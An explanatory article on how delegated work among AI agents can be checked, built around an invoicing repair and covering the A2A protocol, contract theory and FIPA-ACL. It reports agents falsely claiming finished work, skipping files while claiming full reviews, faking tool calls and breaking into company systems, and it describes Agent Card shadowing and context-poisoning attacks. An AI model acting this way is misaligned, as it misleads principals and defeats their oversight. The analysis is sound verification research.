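# Goal Alignment and Verification of Delegated Work in Multi-Agent AI Systems

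## What it means to delegate a task to an AI agent

A language-model agent is software in which a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses and carries out actions toward a goal. The model receives a task in ordinary language and calls a tool, for example to open a file or run a command. It reads the result and chooses the next step, repeating this process until it stops and writes a report. Agents now also pass work to one another, and shared standards such as A2A (for messages between agents) and MCP (for connecting agents to tools) give them a common format for doing so.

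*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes delegation as a sequence of decisions that assign tasks and also transfer authority, responsibility and accountability. The principal is the person or organization an agent acts for. A delegating agent hands a task to a worker agent, which accepts it and returns a result. When the worker agent passes part of the task to another agent, the handovers form a delegation chain.

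Suppose a company finds that its invoicing software charges sales tax on the full price of discounted goods. The company is the principal, and it tells its agent, A, to get the fault repaired. A delegates the repair to B, a coding agent run by an outside firm, with a written specification that the software must compute tax on the discounted price and that nothing else on an invoice may change. B edits the code and delegates the testing to a third agent, C. C tells B that the tests passed, B tells A "done", and A tells the company, which has never dealt with B or C. B is a worker agent in relation to A and a delegating agent in relation to C.

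### Five questions behind "done"

The word "done" runs together five questions, and each calls for its own evidence:

1. Delivery: did the message arrive intact and from the claimed sender?
2. Authority: did the agent have permission for what it did?
3. Execution: did the claimed work actually run?
4. Conformity: does the result meet the specification?
5. Intent: does the specification say what the principal wanted?

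Engineers knew long before language-model agents that reliable delivery does not guarantee a correct result. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984), in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, describe moving a file between two computers. The network can check every packet, but the disk may misread the file, a program may garble it while copying, or a machine may crash halfway. The receiving program therefore has to read the finished copy back from its own disk, compute a checksum (a short value derived from the contents) and return it to the sender for comparison. One network at M.I.T. checked its packets on each hop between gateways, but a faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data in its memory. The fault corrupted an operating system's source files, and their owners had to compare them by hand with old listings.

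Saltzer and colleagues also point out that the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, acknowledged every message it delivered, but applications found little use for these receipts. A sender wants to know whether the receiving application acted on the message, and only that application can confirm it. This works when the application is a conventional program written to send the confirmation after the action, but a language-model agent can report that it did something when it did not.

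B may also overstep its permissions and still send a genuine message. Suppose A allowed B to edit a copy of the invoicing code, and B gave C a login to the live customer records so that C could test on real invoices. A receives B's "Done" unaltered, and the repair may be flawless, but an agent unknown to the company now has access to its customer data. A digital signature would show that B sent the message, but not that B had stayed within the permissions set by the company and A.

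Even if B has every permission it needs, C may never have run the tests, or B may have changed the code after C ran them. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with the record of their actions. Nine reports were inconsistent with the record, and all nine claimed completion. Six of them came from tasks in which the builder created a new agent, and in four of those six the builder vouched for code that had never run in its final form. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, reported that its finished program produced the required output for both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure were inconsistent with the record. Based on this small sample, an agent's admission of failure deserves more trust than its claim of success.

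Suppose next that C ran the tests on the final version and they passed. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought to include. If no test contains an invoice with two discounts, B's repair can get those invoices wrong and violate the specification. *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for deception by agents, contains an extreme example in which an agent announced that all tests passed and the system was ready for release, although it had not changed the faulty function. The visible tests checked only that the code loaded and handled empty input, and a hidden test with real input failed.

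The same gap appears in real work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations between developers and coding agents. In one, the agent merged the changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done." The tests and the upload were real, but the agent had uploaded to the project's main repository, while the request concerned a contributor's separate copy, so the developer still did not have what they had asked for. Of 435 sampled reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. This figure should be read with some care because it counts minor errors, such as a miscounted list, together with serious ones, such as a repair that does not work.

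Finally, B's repair may meet the specification on every future invoice and still leave the company dissatisfied. Customers had complained about last quarter's invoices, and the company wanted those corrected too, but A left this out of the specification. Software engineers distinguish verification from validation. *The difference between verification and validation* (2010), a blog post that began as an answer for NASA's software verification facility, defines verification as checking software against its specification, and validation as checking whether the specification captures the customer's needs. It also attributes most software-related accidents to a failure to validate, without giving figures. Better drafting helps only up to a point, because no contract can specify every eventuality, as the Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *2016 Nobel Prize in Economics* notes.

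A delegation chain makes the problem worse. C received a request to run some tests but no information about last quarter. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organizations for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. If every agent in a chain has a wide zone, a small misunderstanding at the top passes all the way down without any agent questioning it.

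### The principal-agent problem

Economists have studied delegation between people for decades. In 1973, Stephen Ross defined an agency relationship as one in which one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, in a particular domain of decisions. The arrangement goes wrong when the agent's interests differ from the principal's and the agent knows things that the principal does not.

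Economists distinguish two forms of this ignorance. Hidden action, or moral hazard, concerns what the agent does after taking the job. An employer, for example, cannot see whether an employee is working hard. Hidden information, or adverse selection, concerns what the agent knows beforehand, as when the seller of a used car knows about its defects and the buyer does not. A faces both, because it cannot see whether C ran the tests and could not tell, before choosing B, whether B was good at tax calculations.

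Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, put a supervising AI agent in the principal's seat and explain the economics with a gold mine. The owner cannot observe the miner's effort. A good find brings in $2,000 and a bad result $500, and hard work raises the chance of a good find from one third to two thirds. On a fixed wage the miner gains nothing from effort, so he shirks. The owner foresees this, sets the wage at zero (the miner has no other job to go to) and expects

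1/3 × $2,000 + 2/3 × $500 = $1,000.

A bonus of $100 for a good find makes hard work worth the miner's while in the example. The owner's expected profit rises to

2/3 × ($2,000 − $100) + 1/3 × $500 ≈ $1,433.

Nobody has to watch the miner.

The bonus works because the owner can weigh the gold. A can't measure B's work as directly, because it sees only test results and a report, which C and B produce themselves. If A rewards B whenever the tests pass, it rewards any way of passing them, including ones that leave the invoices wrong.

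The differing interests also change. An employee who shirks wants an easier day. An AI agent has no wages or free time, and its goals come from its training and instructions. Some of B's training and instructions come from the outside firm, which has ordinary commercial interests and may prefer to bill for a long job or to save on computing.

Researchers disagree about how far AI agents have interests of their own. Rauba and colleagues hold that models can acquire goals such as self-preservation, and that pursuing them covertly is a rational response to imperfect monitoring. They cite experiments that include simulations in which a model learns that it faces replacement. Tomašev and colleagues think that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, although they acknowledge controlled experiments in which models behaved deceptively. In their account, misalignment can arise without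 a hidden agenda, because designers reward an imperfect measure of what they want and the system learns to score well on that measure.

For routine work such as the invoicing repair, the evidence favours the more cautious account. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of files, without instructing them to deceive or pressuring them to hide anything. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, it misled the reader by claiming a complete review or by not disclosing that the review was incomplete. The scenarios were designed to be demanding, so these rates do not carry over to all agent work.

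Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards the appearance of completion. When a task is easy, a model that reports finishing it has generally done so, but claiming to have finished a long or tedious task takes less effort than doing it. They did not test this explanation, but they note that OpenAI traced false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

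A firm can also copy and rerun an AI agent, which it cannot do with an employee. It can start fifty instances of B from the same model, or give B the same task twice from a clean start. Reruns show how unreliable a single report is. Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, did each of Smyth and colleagues' five reviews twenty times. It looked at every file in 39 of the hundred runs, said its review was incomplete in 25 and falsely claimed a complete review in 36. A could therefore give B the job several times and compare the results. However, agreement among copies is weaker evidence than agreement among independent people, because the copies share any mistakes that come from their training. Tomašev and colleagues warn of the same effect on a larger scale, where failures become correlated if the agents that take on work are too similar.

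### Checking the outcome and checking the process

A can check B's work in two ways. In an outcome check, A examines the result, for example by running the repaired software on sample invoices and comparing its totals with the correct totals. In a process check, A examines how the work was done, for example by reading the log to see which files B changed and whether C ran the tests. Outcome checks mainly address conformity, while process checks mainly address execution and authority. One cannot replace the other, since B's repair may be correct even if C never ran a test.

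Economic theory supports using both results and evidence about conduct to judge an agent's work. Employers often cannot monitor effort and must base rewards on results alone, as UNSW's *What is contract theory and why it deserved a Nobel Prize* (2016) explains. But Holmstrom (1979) proved, within his model, that any additional information about the agent's action, however imperfect, can make both sides better off. Results depend partly on luck, and evidence about conduct helps separate luck from effort.

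An experiment in *Incident-Arena* (2026), a benchmark on repairing faults in running systems, shows that a process check can miss a failed repair. A program outside the agent's reach reintroduced a database fault about once per second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault resolved. In each of those 11, it had made a test entry that succeeded in the moment before the fault returned, so anyone reading the log would have found a real test that passed. The benchmark's outcome checks, which looked at the state of the system, marked all 11 runs as failures. The experiment covered only one agent configuration on one altered task, so it is better evidence about checks than about how often agents make this mistake.

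An outcome check must also test the right thing. In another of Yang and colleagues' cases, an agent uploaded a fix and reported that the live service was "deployed and healthy". The service was healthy but still running the old version.

The reader of a review or an audit does not know in advance what the agent should have found. Smyth and colleagues could measure how many defects the agents missed only because they had planted the defects in the files. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for runs that opened every file. A company that commissions such a review has no list of planted defects to check against, but it could immediately see from the log of opened files which ones the agent had skipped.

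Rauba and colleagues point out that monitoring stops being practical for a human once it takes longer than the task itself. A supervising agent can keep monitoring for longer, but it can hold only a limited amount of text at a time, and it loses track of details as that text grows. Software can do some of the reading. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the preceding record. It caught 86.98% of the unfaithful claims, while the same model caught 59.71% when given a one-sentence request to look for them. These figures cover only claims that the available records could confirm or refute.

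A does not automatically have such records. B's operator may keep its log private, and A is another step removed from C's log, so A may have only B's account of what C did. Smyth and colleagues quote a warning in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5 that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them" (subagents are worker agents that the main agent starts). In a separate experiment, they required six models to use subagents. The reviews covered more files, but 83% to 100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, still did not disclose that they were incomplete.

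A also needs the log to be protected, because a log that B can write to is no better evidence than B's own statements. After agents in an OpenAI evaluation broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, examined roughly 1,300 transcripts. Smyth and colleagues report that at least 96 showed clear evidence of faked tool calls by agents that expected the scorer to read their transcripts.

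## A2A: what a task marked "completed" guarantees

The invoicing repair would probably use two standards. B would connect to its tools, such as the code repository and test runner, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in late 2024. A would communicate with B through Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google published in April 2025.

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. It publishes a list of its tools, each with a description and a schema that formally defines the inputs the tool accepts. The agent reads the list, picks a tool, sends a structured request and receives a structured result or a standard error. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 agent protocols, uses a tool called `book_flight` to show the limits of this structure. The schema can establish that a request has the right form, but the agent and the tool's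 maker may still have different ideas of what a flight booking includes. In B's case, MCP can make sure that the test program receives a valid folder name and returns its results in a readable form, but not that the tests cover discounted invoices.

A2A covers the handover of work from one agent to another. The receiving agent may work for hours, come back with questions or refuse the job, so A2A organizes the exchange around a task, which is a record with an identifier and a state, such as "completed", that changes as the work proceeds.

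### From Agent Card to artifact

The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the side that requests work the client and the side that does it the server. A is therefore the client and B is the server, and B also becomes a client when it passes the testing to C.

A starts by downloading B's Agent Card, a machine-readable file that B's operator publishes at a fixed path on its web domain. The card contains B's name and address, the skills it offers and the kind of login it requires. Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, a two-part guide for developers, calls the examples that accompany each skill "closer to product copy than to documentation". If the card lists tax calculations, that is the operator's description of its own product, and A still doesn't know whether B does them well.

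The card also determines where A sends the work, so attackers have a reason to forge it. Ghumare cites two attacks described by the security company Palo Alto Networks. In shadowing, an attacker copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so A sends the company's invoicing code to a stranger. In context poisoning, the attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, and A's language model reads them along with its real instructions.

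Signed Agent Cards are the main defence. B's operator puts the card into a standard form, with fixed field order and spacing, so that the same content always produces the same bytes. It then signs those bytes with a private key. A puts the card it received into the same form, fetches the operator's public key and checks the signature. If anyone has changed the address since the card was signed, the check fails.

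Ghumare explains that the signature on a card protects the card's integrity, and that A has to decide separately whether it trusts the organization behind the key. An impostor can write its own card and sign it with its own key, and the signature will be valid. The Linux Foundation's April 2026 press release, *A2A protocol surpasses 150 organizations lands in major cloud platforms*, therefore claims too much for signed cards when it presents them as a means of verifying identity.

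A then logs in by the method listed on the card, for example by attaching a secret token to its requests. The A2A Project requires a server that lists tasks to show each client only the tasks that client may see, so another customer of the outside firm should not be able to browse the company's repair. The login only establishes who is calling, so it doesn't determine what B may do with the company's data once B has the job.

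Next, A sends a message made up of one or more parts, which can hold text, files or structured data. One part contains A's specification (compute tax on the discounted price, change nothing else). B's server can confirm that it accepts this type of content, but it has no general way to confirm that B's model has interpreted the specification correctly. The server responds with a task, or with a plain message if the request is simple enough. A plain message has no associated task, so A receives no "completed" status.

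Once there is a task, it is always in one of nine states. One is a technical placeholder, and the other eight would mean the following in the invoicing example:

| State | Meaning for the repair |
|---|---|
| Submitted | B's server has acknowledged the task |
| Working | B is working on it |
| Input required | B has paused and needs information from A |
| Authorization required | B has paused and needs a credential or an approval |
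| Completed | B reports that it finished successfully |
| Failed | B reports that it finished with an error |
| Canceled | The task stopped after a cancellation |
| Rejected | B declined to do the task |

A can ask for the current state at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give B's server an address to send them to. The last method suits long jobs. Ghumare warns that the server has to attempt delivery at least once but may deliver the same notice twice, so A must not pay B again when a second "completed" arrives. Ghumare also warns that A should use a different secret token for each address it registers, so that a token leaked from one job can't be used to forge notices about another.

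The two paused states also let an agent ask for what it needs to continue. Suppose C needs a login to the live customer records. In the earlier example, B handed one over. Under A2A, C can move its task to "authorization required" and explain what it needs. B can refuse, or it can move its own task into the same state and pass the request up to A, which can take it to the company. Ghumare lists some sensible restrictions. The change of state grants no permission by itself, and a credential that C obtains during one pause does not automatically cover later requests on the same task. Credentials should also be sent outside the chain of messages, because otherwise every agent in the chain could read them.

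This gives an honest agent a proper way to ask, but it does not stop B from sharing a login it already has.

When B finishes the repair, it sends the result as an artifact, the protocol's term for whatever a task produces. Here the artifact would be the changed code, perhaps with a test report. The task's state then changes to "completed".

### The worker agent marks its own work

B's side makes that last change. Ghumare's guide shows the whole sequence in a short sample worker, cut down from the A2A project's own beginner's example. The program announces the task, sets the state to "working" and passes the request to the agent. When the agent returns text, the program sends it as an artifact, and the next instruction sets the state to "completed" with the message "Done!".

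The sample code doesn't check the agent's text. If the agent replied that it could not find the tax fault, the program would deliver that reply and mark the task completed. In this code, "completed" means only that the call to the agent returned without crashing. The sample is for teaching, and a careful operator would test the result before sending the final status, but A can't tell from "completed" whether B's operator did so.

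Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference page for A2A developers on its platform, defines "completed" as the state of a task that "has finished successfully". This definition leaves open who judges success and by what standard. The A2A Project's rules for sending messages, streaming updates and retrieving tasks, set out in its specification, require the stream of updates to close when the task reaches a final state, but they do not require anyone to compare the artifact with the request before the state changes.

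The protocol is strict about form, however. According to Ghumare, version 1.0 servers raise an error if a worker sends a status update before announcing the task or a plain message after announcing it. The project also supplies testing tools, including an inspector that shows an agent's raw messages next to a report on whether they are valid. A developer can use these tools to confirm that B follows the protocol correctly, but B could pass every test and still compute the tax on the full price.

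A task in any of the four end states (completed, failed, canceled or rejected) also cannot restart or accept further messages. If A discovers that invoices with two discounts are still wrong, it has to open a new task, which can refer back to the old one. The A2A Project's *Life of a task* justifies this rule by saying that clients can rely on a finished task and its artifacts staying unchanged. This is useful in a dispute because it preserves a record of what B delivered and when. But the old task stays "completed", and no state records whether A accepted the work or found it faulty, so a manager who counts completed tasks would count the failed repair as a success.

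A "completed" status is somewhat better evidence than the ARPANET's receipts because it comes from the application that did the work. But that application is a language-model agent, and its report is weaker evidence than a conventional program's confirmation.

### Why the designers left the check out

A2A leaves out checking deliberately, under a principle called opaque execution. Agents work together based on their declared capabilities and the information they exchange, and they don't have to share their plans, reasoning or tools. B's firm may have spent years on its repair methods, and its logs may contain other customers' code. If the standard required it to show these to every client, it and most firms like it would stay out of the network.

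In June 2025, Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. The project's founding members included Amazon Web Services, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow. Several of these companies compete for the same customers, and the appeal of A2A is that they can connect their agents without showing one another how the agents work.

The designers also want each standard to do one job. The A2A Project's *A2A and MCP* describes the two protocols as complementary layers, with A2A connecting agents to each other and MCP connecting each agent to its tools. AP2 handles payment in another layer, keeping signed records of what a user authorized. By the same logic, checking a finished task belongs in a layer above A2A or with A itself.

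This is a good argument, and the end-to-end principle supports it. Only the party that knows what the result is for can judge whether it is right. A correct invoice has almost nothing in common with a correct translation or driving route, so a general protocol could not contain a test for all three. FIPA-ACL, an older standard that put beliefs and intentions into messages, is also a discouraging precedent. Yuan and colleagues count it among the early agent languages that defined meaning in detail but depended on hand-built vocabularies and proved hard to scale.

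Anyone who needs more can add it through an extension. *A2A Extensions* (Stephens, Bu and colleagues, 2025), Google's announcement of the mechanism, explains that developers can add functions beyond the core protocol and that clients can set further requirements for the agents they deal with. For instance, A could require an extension that makes B attach the output of a named set of tests. The A2A Project's *Extension and binding governance* sets out how an experimental extension becomes official, and some extensions may eventually move into the core protocol.

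Many companies have accepted these terms. IBM merged its rival protocol into A2A in August 2025. Version 1.0, the first stable version, followed in March 2026, and on 17 August 2026 the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP and operates under the Linux Foundation. Microsoft (2026) described version 1.0 as ready for production use when it announced support in its own agent software. In April 2026 the Linux Foundation counted more than 150 supporting organizations, while Google's *A year of open collaboration* (2026) put the number of technology companies at over 100. These counts of supporters don't measure how much work agents delegate through A2A, or how much of it is done correctly.

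The weak point in the designers' case is that A may lack the information it needs for its check. Under opaque execution, A can still largely check the outcome, because it receives the changed code and can run it on invoices whose correct totals it knows. Checking the process is harder, because A has no right to see which files B changed or whether C ran the tests. The rule permits secrecy without requiring it, so B may share its log, but A would have to trust that B had not edited it first.

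Delegation chains make this harder. A's task record covers only A's dealings with B. If B passes the testing to C, B and C have a separate task with its own identifier and "completed" status, and A might never learn that it exists. Ghumare reports that developers already complain about this, since one request can pass through A2A to a second agent and from there through MCP to several tools, with each layer keeping its own records. He advises operators to label their records with A2A's task identifiers from the start. This helps a company that runs all the agents itself but does little for one that hires an outside firm.

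### Two surveys of what the protocols lack

Yuan and colleagues sort the functions of an agent protocol into three layers, modelled on human conversation. The communication layer delivers the message. The syntactic layer gives it an agreed structure. The semantic layer makes sure both sides mean the same thing, through clarification, shared context and verification.

Their idea of verification is demanding. The request would state, in a form a program can check, what must be true before and after the work and what evidence the worker must supply. Each check would record a pass or fail, with reasons. For the invoicing repair, A would send the tax rule and a condition such as "no other field on any invoice changes", and a program would test B's code against both before anyone called the task complete.

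The survey rates each protocol's support for three functions per layer as full, partial or none. Thirteen of the 18 protocols fully support transport, the most basic function, but support in the semantic layer is uneven. MCP supports none of the three semantic functions. A2A does better than most, with full support for clarification and shared context and partial support for verification. The less familiar Agora and PXP fully support all three.

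These ratings are based mainly on official specifications and stated design goals, and the survey presents them as an interpretation, not a test of performance. The table gives A2A full marks for clarification, which is hard to reconcile with the surrounding text. There, Yuan and colleagues name A2A among the protocols that don't specify how agents should resolve ambiguity. They use the instruction "Book a flight to Springfield" to argue that current protocols have no built-in way to ask which Springfield the customer means.

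The table is more accurate. The "input required" state lets a worker agent stop and ask a question, so B could use it to find out whether the company also wants last quarter's invoices corrected. But A2A leaves it to B's model to notice that there is something to ask. A's specification never mentioned last quarter, and it reads as a complete and sensible request.

The survey's more practical objection is that when a protocol has no semantic functions, developers build them into prompts, adapters and the software that coordinates the agents. A might have one arrangement with B about test reports and a different one with the next coding agent. Each can work well, but as they multiply, they bring back some of the custom integration that a common protocol was meant to replace.

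*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) is harsher. It rates five protocols on six functions: admitting and removing members, structured debate, voting, preserving minority views, escalating decisions to humans, and keeping tamper-evident records that let others reconstruct a decision. Full support earns two points and partial support one, so the maximum is 12. A2A gets 1 point, for partially supporting membership through its Agent Cards. MCP also gets 1. The highest score is 2, shared by IBM's former protocol and ERC-8004, a proposed standard for blockchain registries of agents' identities, reputations and independent validations.

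Kang and Diponegoro's scale, on which A2A scores 1 out of 12, measures how well a protocol supports groups of agents that make decisions together. Their main example has five agents deciding whether a software design meets a company's compliance rules. The invoicing repair involves no group decision, so the low score is less damning here than it looks. Voting would not improve the repair either, because five agents that had all read B's false report could debate it, reach a quorum and still approve the faulty code. A protocol could score 12 out of 12 and, like A2A, still not establish whether completed work conforms to the request.

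Two of the six functions do matter for delegated work. One is human escalation, which Kang and Diponegoro rate as absent from A2A, but this seems too strict. An agent that needs a person's approval can move a task to "authorization required", and agents can pass the request up the chain until it reaches a person. Kang and Diponegoro look for defined conditions that trigger an escalation, and A2A lets the agent decide when to pause. But they rate a protocol as giving partial support if it covers part of a function, and by that rule A2A should get partial support for human escalation.

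Their criticism is correct about records. One of A2A's example extensions, Traceability, adds identifiers that help an operator follow a request from system to system, but it does not protect records against later changes. B's operator could alter its records after a complaint, and the extension would not reveal the change. For a company that wants to know whether C really ran the tests, this gap is more serious than the lack of voting.

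Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that extensions could supply all six functions, but observe that nobody had proposed one that did as of June 2026. They say A2A had been public for six months or more, which understates the delay: by then, Google had announced the extension mechanism nine months earlier and the protocol five months before that. The A2A Project's example extensions include one that adds timestamps, one called Traceability and one that routes requests to suitable agents. None of them checks whether an artifact satisfies the request. The designers are right that extensions can technically add the rest, but they had not yet produced a common way to check results.

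Commercial platforms fill some of the gaps, but not this one. Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running agents, combines a registry of A2A Agent Cards with permission rules and an activity log. Kang and Diponegoro found that it does not verify the capabilities agents claim. A company using it would have better evidence about B's permissions, but would still have only the outside firm's word that B understands sales tax.

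### Is it only message passing?

A2A does more than pass messages, although IBM's *What is A2A protocol (Agent2Agent)?* describes it as a messaging tier and critics use similar words less sympathetically. The protocol also keeps a durable record of each task, allows a forged address on a signed card to be detected, and gives an agent a formal way to stop and wait for permission. These features help with delivery and, to a lesser extent, with authority.

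"Completed" is agent B's report on its own work. A2A gives that report a standard form and makes it permanent, so agent A, which delegated the task, knows exactly what B claimed. But A has no more evidence that the work is correct than if B had written "completed" in an email.

A can allow for this without any change to the protocol. If the company's software also communicates with A through A2A, A has its own task to report on. It can leave that task in the "working" state after B's "completed" arrives, run the repaired code on invoices with known totals, and open a new task for B if any of the results are wrong. The sample client in Ghumare's guide stops listening and drops the task at any of the four end states, without checking the work, so a developer who copies it will have to add the check.

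## FIPA-ACL: a standard that put beliefs and intentions into messages

A2A standardizes the form of a worker agent's "completed" but leaves its meaning to whoever runs the agent. Two older agent communication languages tried to standardize the meaning too. According to course slides by Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne (2013), the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) came from the Knowledge Sharing Effort, a project funded by DARPA, the U.S. military's research agency. FIPA-ACL came from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a non-profit in Geneva with 56 members in 2002, mostly companies and universities. Both languages were meant for conventional programs, decades before anyone built agents on language models.

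### Messages as actions

Both languages are based on speech act theory, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle developed from the observation that people act by speaking. An employee who says "I'll have it ready by Friday" makes a promise, and a manager who says "You may use the customer records" grants a permission. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Agent Communication*, separate the type of act from its content. The same content, such as "the door is open", can follow "I inform that", "I request that" or "I promise that". KQML and FIPA-ACL each have a short list of standard labels for the types. FIPA's list has 22, including "inform", "request", "refuse" and "propose".

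Researchers defined the labels by borrowing from automated planning, in which a program chooses actions by their preconditions and effects. A robot has to be at a door to open it, and afterwards the door is open. For a message, the preconditions and effects concern what the two agents believe and want. In the version of "request" that Wooldridge, Parsons and Payne teach, the speaker must want the action and believe that the listener can do it. The only effect is that the listener learns what the speaker wants, because a speaker generally can't force a listener to want the same thing.

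### What "inform" means

FIPA (2002), in its *Communicative Act Library Specification*, defines "inform" along these lines. When agent i informs agent j of a statement φ, the definition has two parts:

Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)

Intended effect: Bⱼφ

The letter B here stands for "believes", not for agent B. Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its opposite. Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but thinks one of the two is more likely. The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". In words, the sender must believe the statement and must not believe that the receiver already has a view on it. The sender intends the receiver to come to believe it.

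To use "inform" to tell A that the repair is done, B must believe that it is and must not think that A already has an opinion, though B doesn't have to check. If A has written that the repair has probably worked, B should use "confirm" instead. If A thinks the repair has failed and B believes otherwise, B should use "disconfirm". These rules don't fit ordinary business very well. Once A has accepted that the repair is done, B can't use "inform" to say so again in a closing summary, because B now believes that A already knows.

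The intended effect may not happen, because FIPA leaves A to decide whether to trust B's sincerity and reliability. A may conclude from the message only that B believes the repair is done and wants A to believe it too, which doesn't establish that the invoices are right. If C falsely told B that the tests had passed and B believed it, B's message would satisfy the definition even though the software still overcharged customers.

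A deliberate lie would break the rule, but the standard barely addresses lying. A footnote to "confirm" mentions that an agent might have reasons to be insincere, such as protecting confidential information, but places these cases outside the specification's scope.

### Nobody can look up a belief

A might want to know whether B follows the standard. Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, calls it trivial to check the form of an agent's messages, and examines whether a program respects the meaning of the messages it sends.

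He treats FIPA's precondition as a specification for the sender. To show that B complies with "inform", someone would have to prove that B's program never sends a statement that B doesn't believe. Computer scientists can prove that a program keeps a variable within certain limits, but they don't know how to establish what an arbitrary program believes, so they can't carry out this proof. Even if the outside firm handed over B's complete code, A would have no agreed way to find B's beliefs in it. A later article, *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages* (Wooldridge, 2000), states that a verifiable language should let an independent observer determine whether an agent conforms to it.

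Wooldridge proposes replacing belief with a kind of knowledge that depends only on the program's state, meaning its place in the code and the contents of its memory. The program knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation in which the program would be in that state.

In the invoicing example, suppose B's only evidence that the tests passed is C's message. C could have sent that message without running anything, and B's memory would be the same either way. Under this definition, B therefore doesn't know that the tests passed and may not inform A that they did. Now suppose B runs the tests itself, and its code sends "tests passed" only after every test has succeeded. If the test program works, B does know that the tests passed, and somebody with the code can prove it.

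The rule is stricter than FIPA's, because an agent can believe something false but can only know what is true. It is also hard to apply outside small examples, and Wooldridge presents his language as a proof of concept. The observer needs the code, which B's operator can keep private under opaque execution. If B is a language-model agent, even the code may not help much, since the model produces its words through calculations over billions of numbers and can write "tests passed" at any point. B's operator could avoid this problem by having a conventional program, instead of the model, send the announcement after running the tests.

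### Commitments instead of beliefs

The computer scientist Munindar Singh went further and based the meaning of messages on social commitments, which are obligations that one agent takes on toward another. He did so because outsiders have no uniform way to determine the beliefs and intentions of independent agents from different makers.

FIPA's library defines "agree" as a special case of "inform", in which the sender reports its own intention. If B agrees to repair the software, B has told A that it intends to do so. Under FIPA's logic, an agent keeps an intention until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is unachievable. B's intention therefore ends if B mistakenly believes that the repair works, and the definition of "agree" includes no obligation to A that would remain. Wooldridge points out that neither the original KQML nor FIPA-ACL had an act that commits the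 sender to a course of action. His own language adds two, one for promising to do something and one for promising not to.

With a commitment, A would instead send B forty invoices with their correct totals and ask for a repair that reproduces all of them by Friday. By accepting, B takes on a commitment to A to deliver that repair. B discharges the commitment by delivering code that gets all forty totals right in time, and violates it if even one total is still wrong after Friday. A can also release B, for instance if the company decides to replace the software. Anyone with the messages, the invoices and the delivered code can work out which of these happened without knowing B's state of mind.

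The meaning of "the repair is done" also changes. B is now responsible for the statement being true, so an honest mistake counts against B as much as a lie. This is harsher than FIPA's rule, but it suits A better because the company's customers pay the wrong tax in either case.

A commitment can be checked only if others can see the relevant facts. A can check the forty totals because it receives the code. If B had instead promised that C would run the tests before delivery, A would again have to rely on logs that B and C keep. Testing on the forty invoices can also miss faults, as any set of tests can. And B faces no penalty for a violation unless the parties also have an enforceable contract.

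### Contract Net: announcing and awarding tasks

Agents also need a way to reach such agreements, and one existed well before either language. *The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a network of computers that share out work by bidding for it. The computer handing out a task is the manager, and the one that takes it on is the contractor. These roles last only for the task, so a contractor can split its work and award parts to others, becoming their manager. B does the same when it gives the testing to C.

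Smith tried the protocol in a simulated network of sensors and processors that maps vehicle traffic. One processor, number 25, needs sensor readings, so it broadcasts an announcement with four parts:

- a brief description of the task
- who may bid (only computers with a sensor in the same area)
- what a bid must contain (the bidder's position and the name and type of each of its sensors)
- a deadline

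Each sensor computer ranks the announcements it receives and sends a bid to the nearest manager. Computer 42 offers three sensors, and the manager awards it a contract that uses two of them. Computer 42, now the contractor, sends its results in a final report, or in interim reports along the way.

FIPA adopted this procedure and added messages for rejecting and confirming bids. Its *Contract Net Interaction Protocol Specification* (FIPA, 2002) also makes proposals binding. Suppose A calls for proposals from five coding agents and sets a deadline for replies, so that it doesn't wait forever for an agent that never answers. One agent doesn't answer, one refuses, and three propose a price and a delivery date. A accepts B's proposal and rejects the other two. B is then committed to doing the repair.

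When B finishes the work, it sends "inform-done", or "failure" if it couldn't complete it. The protocol then ends, with no step for A to accept or dispute the result. "Inform-done" is a kind of "inform", so under FIPA's definition it means that B believes the task is done. A2A's "completed" is a similar report from B, but A2A doesn't require B to believe it.

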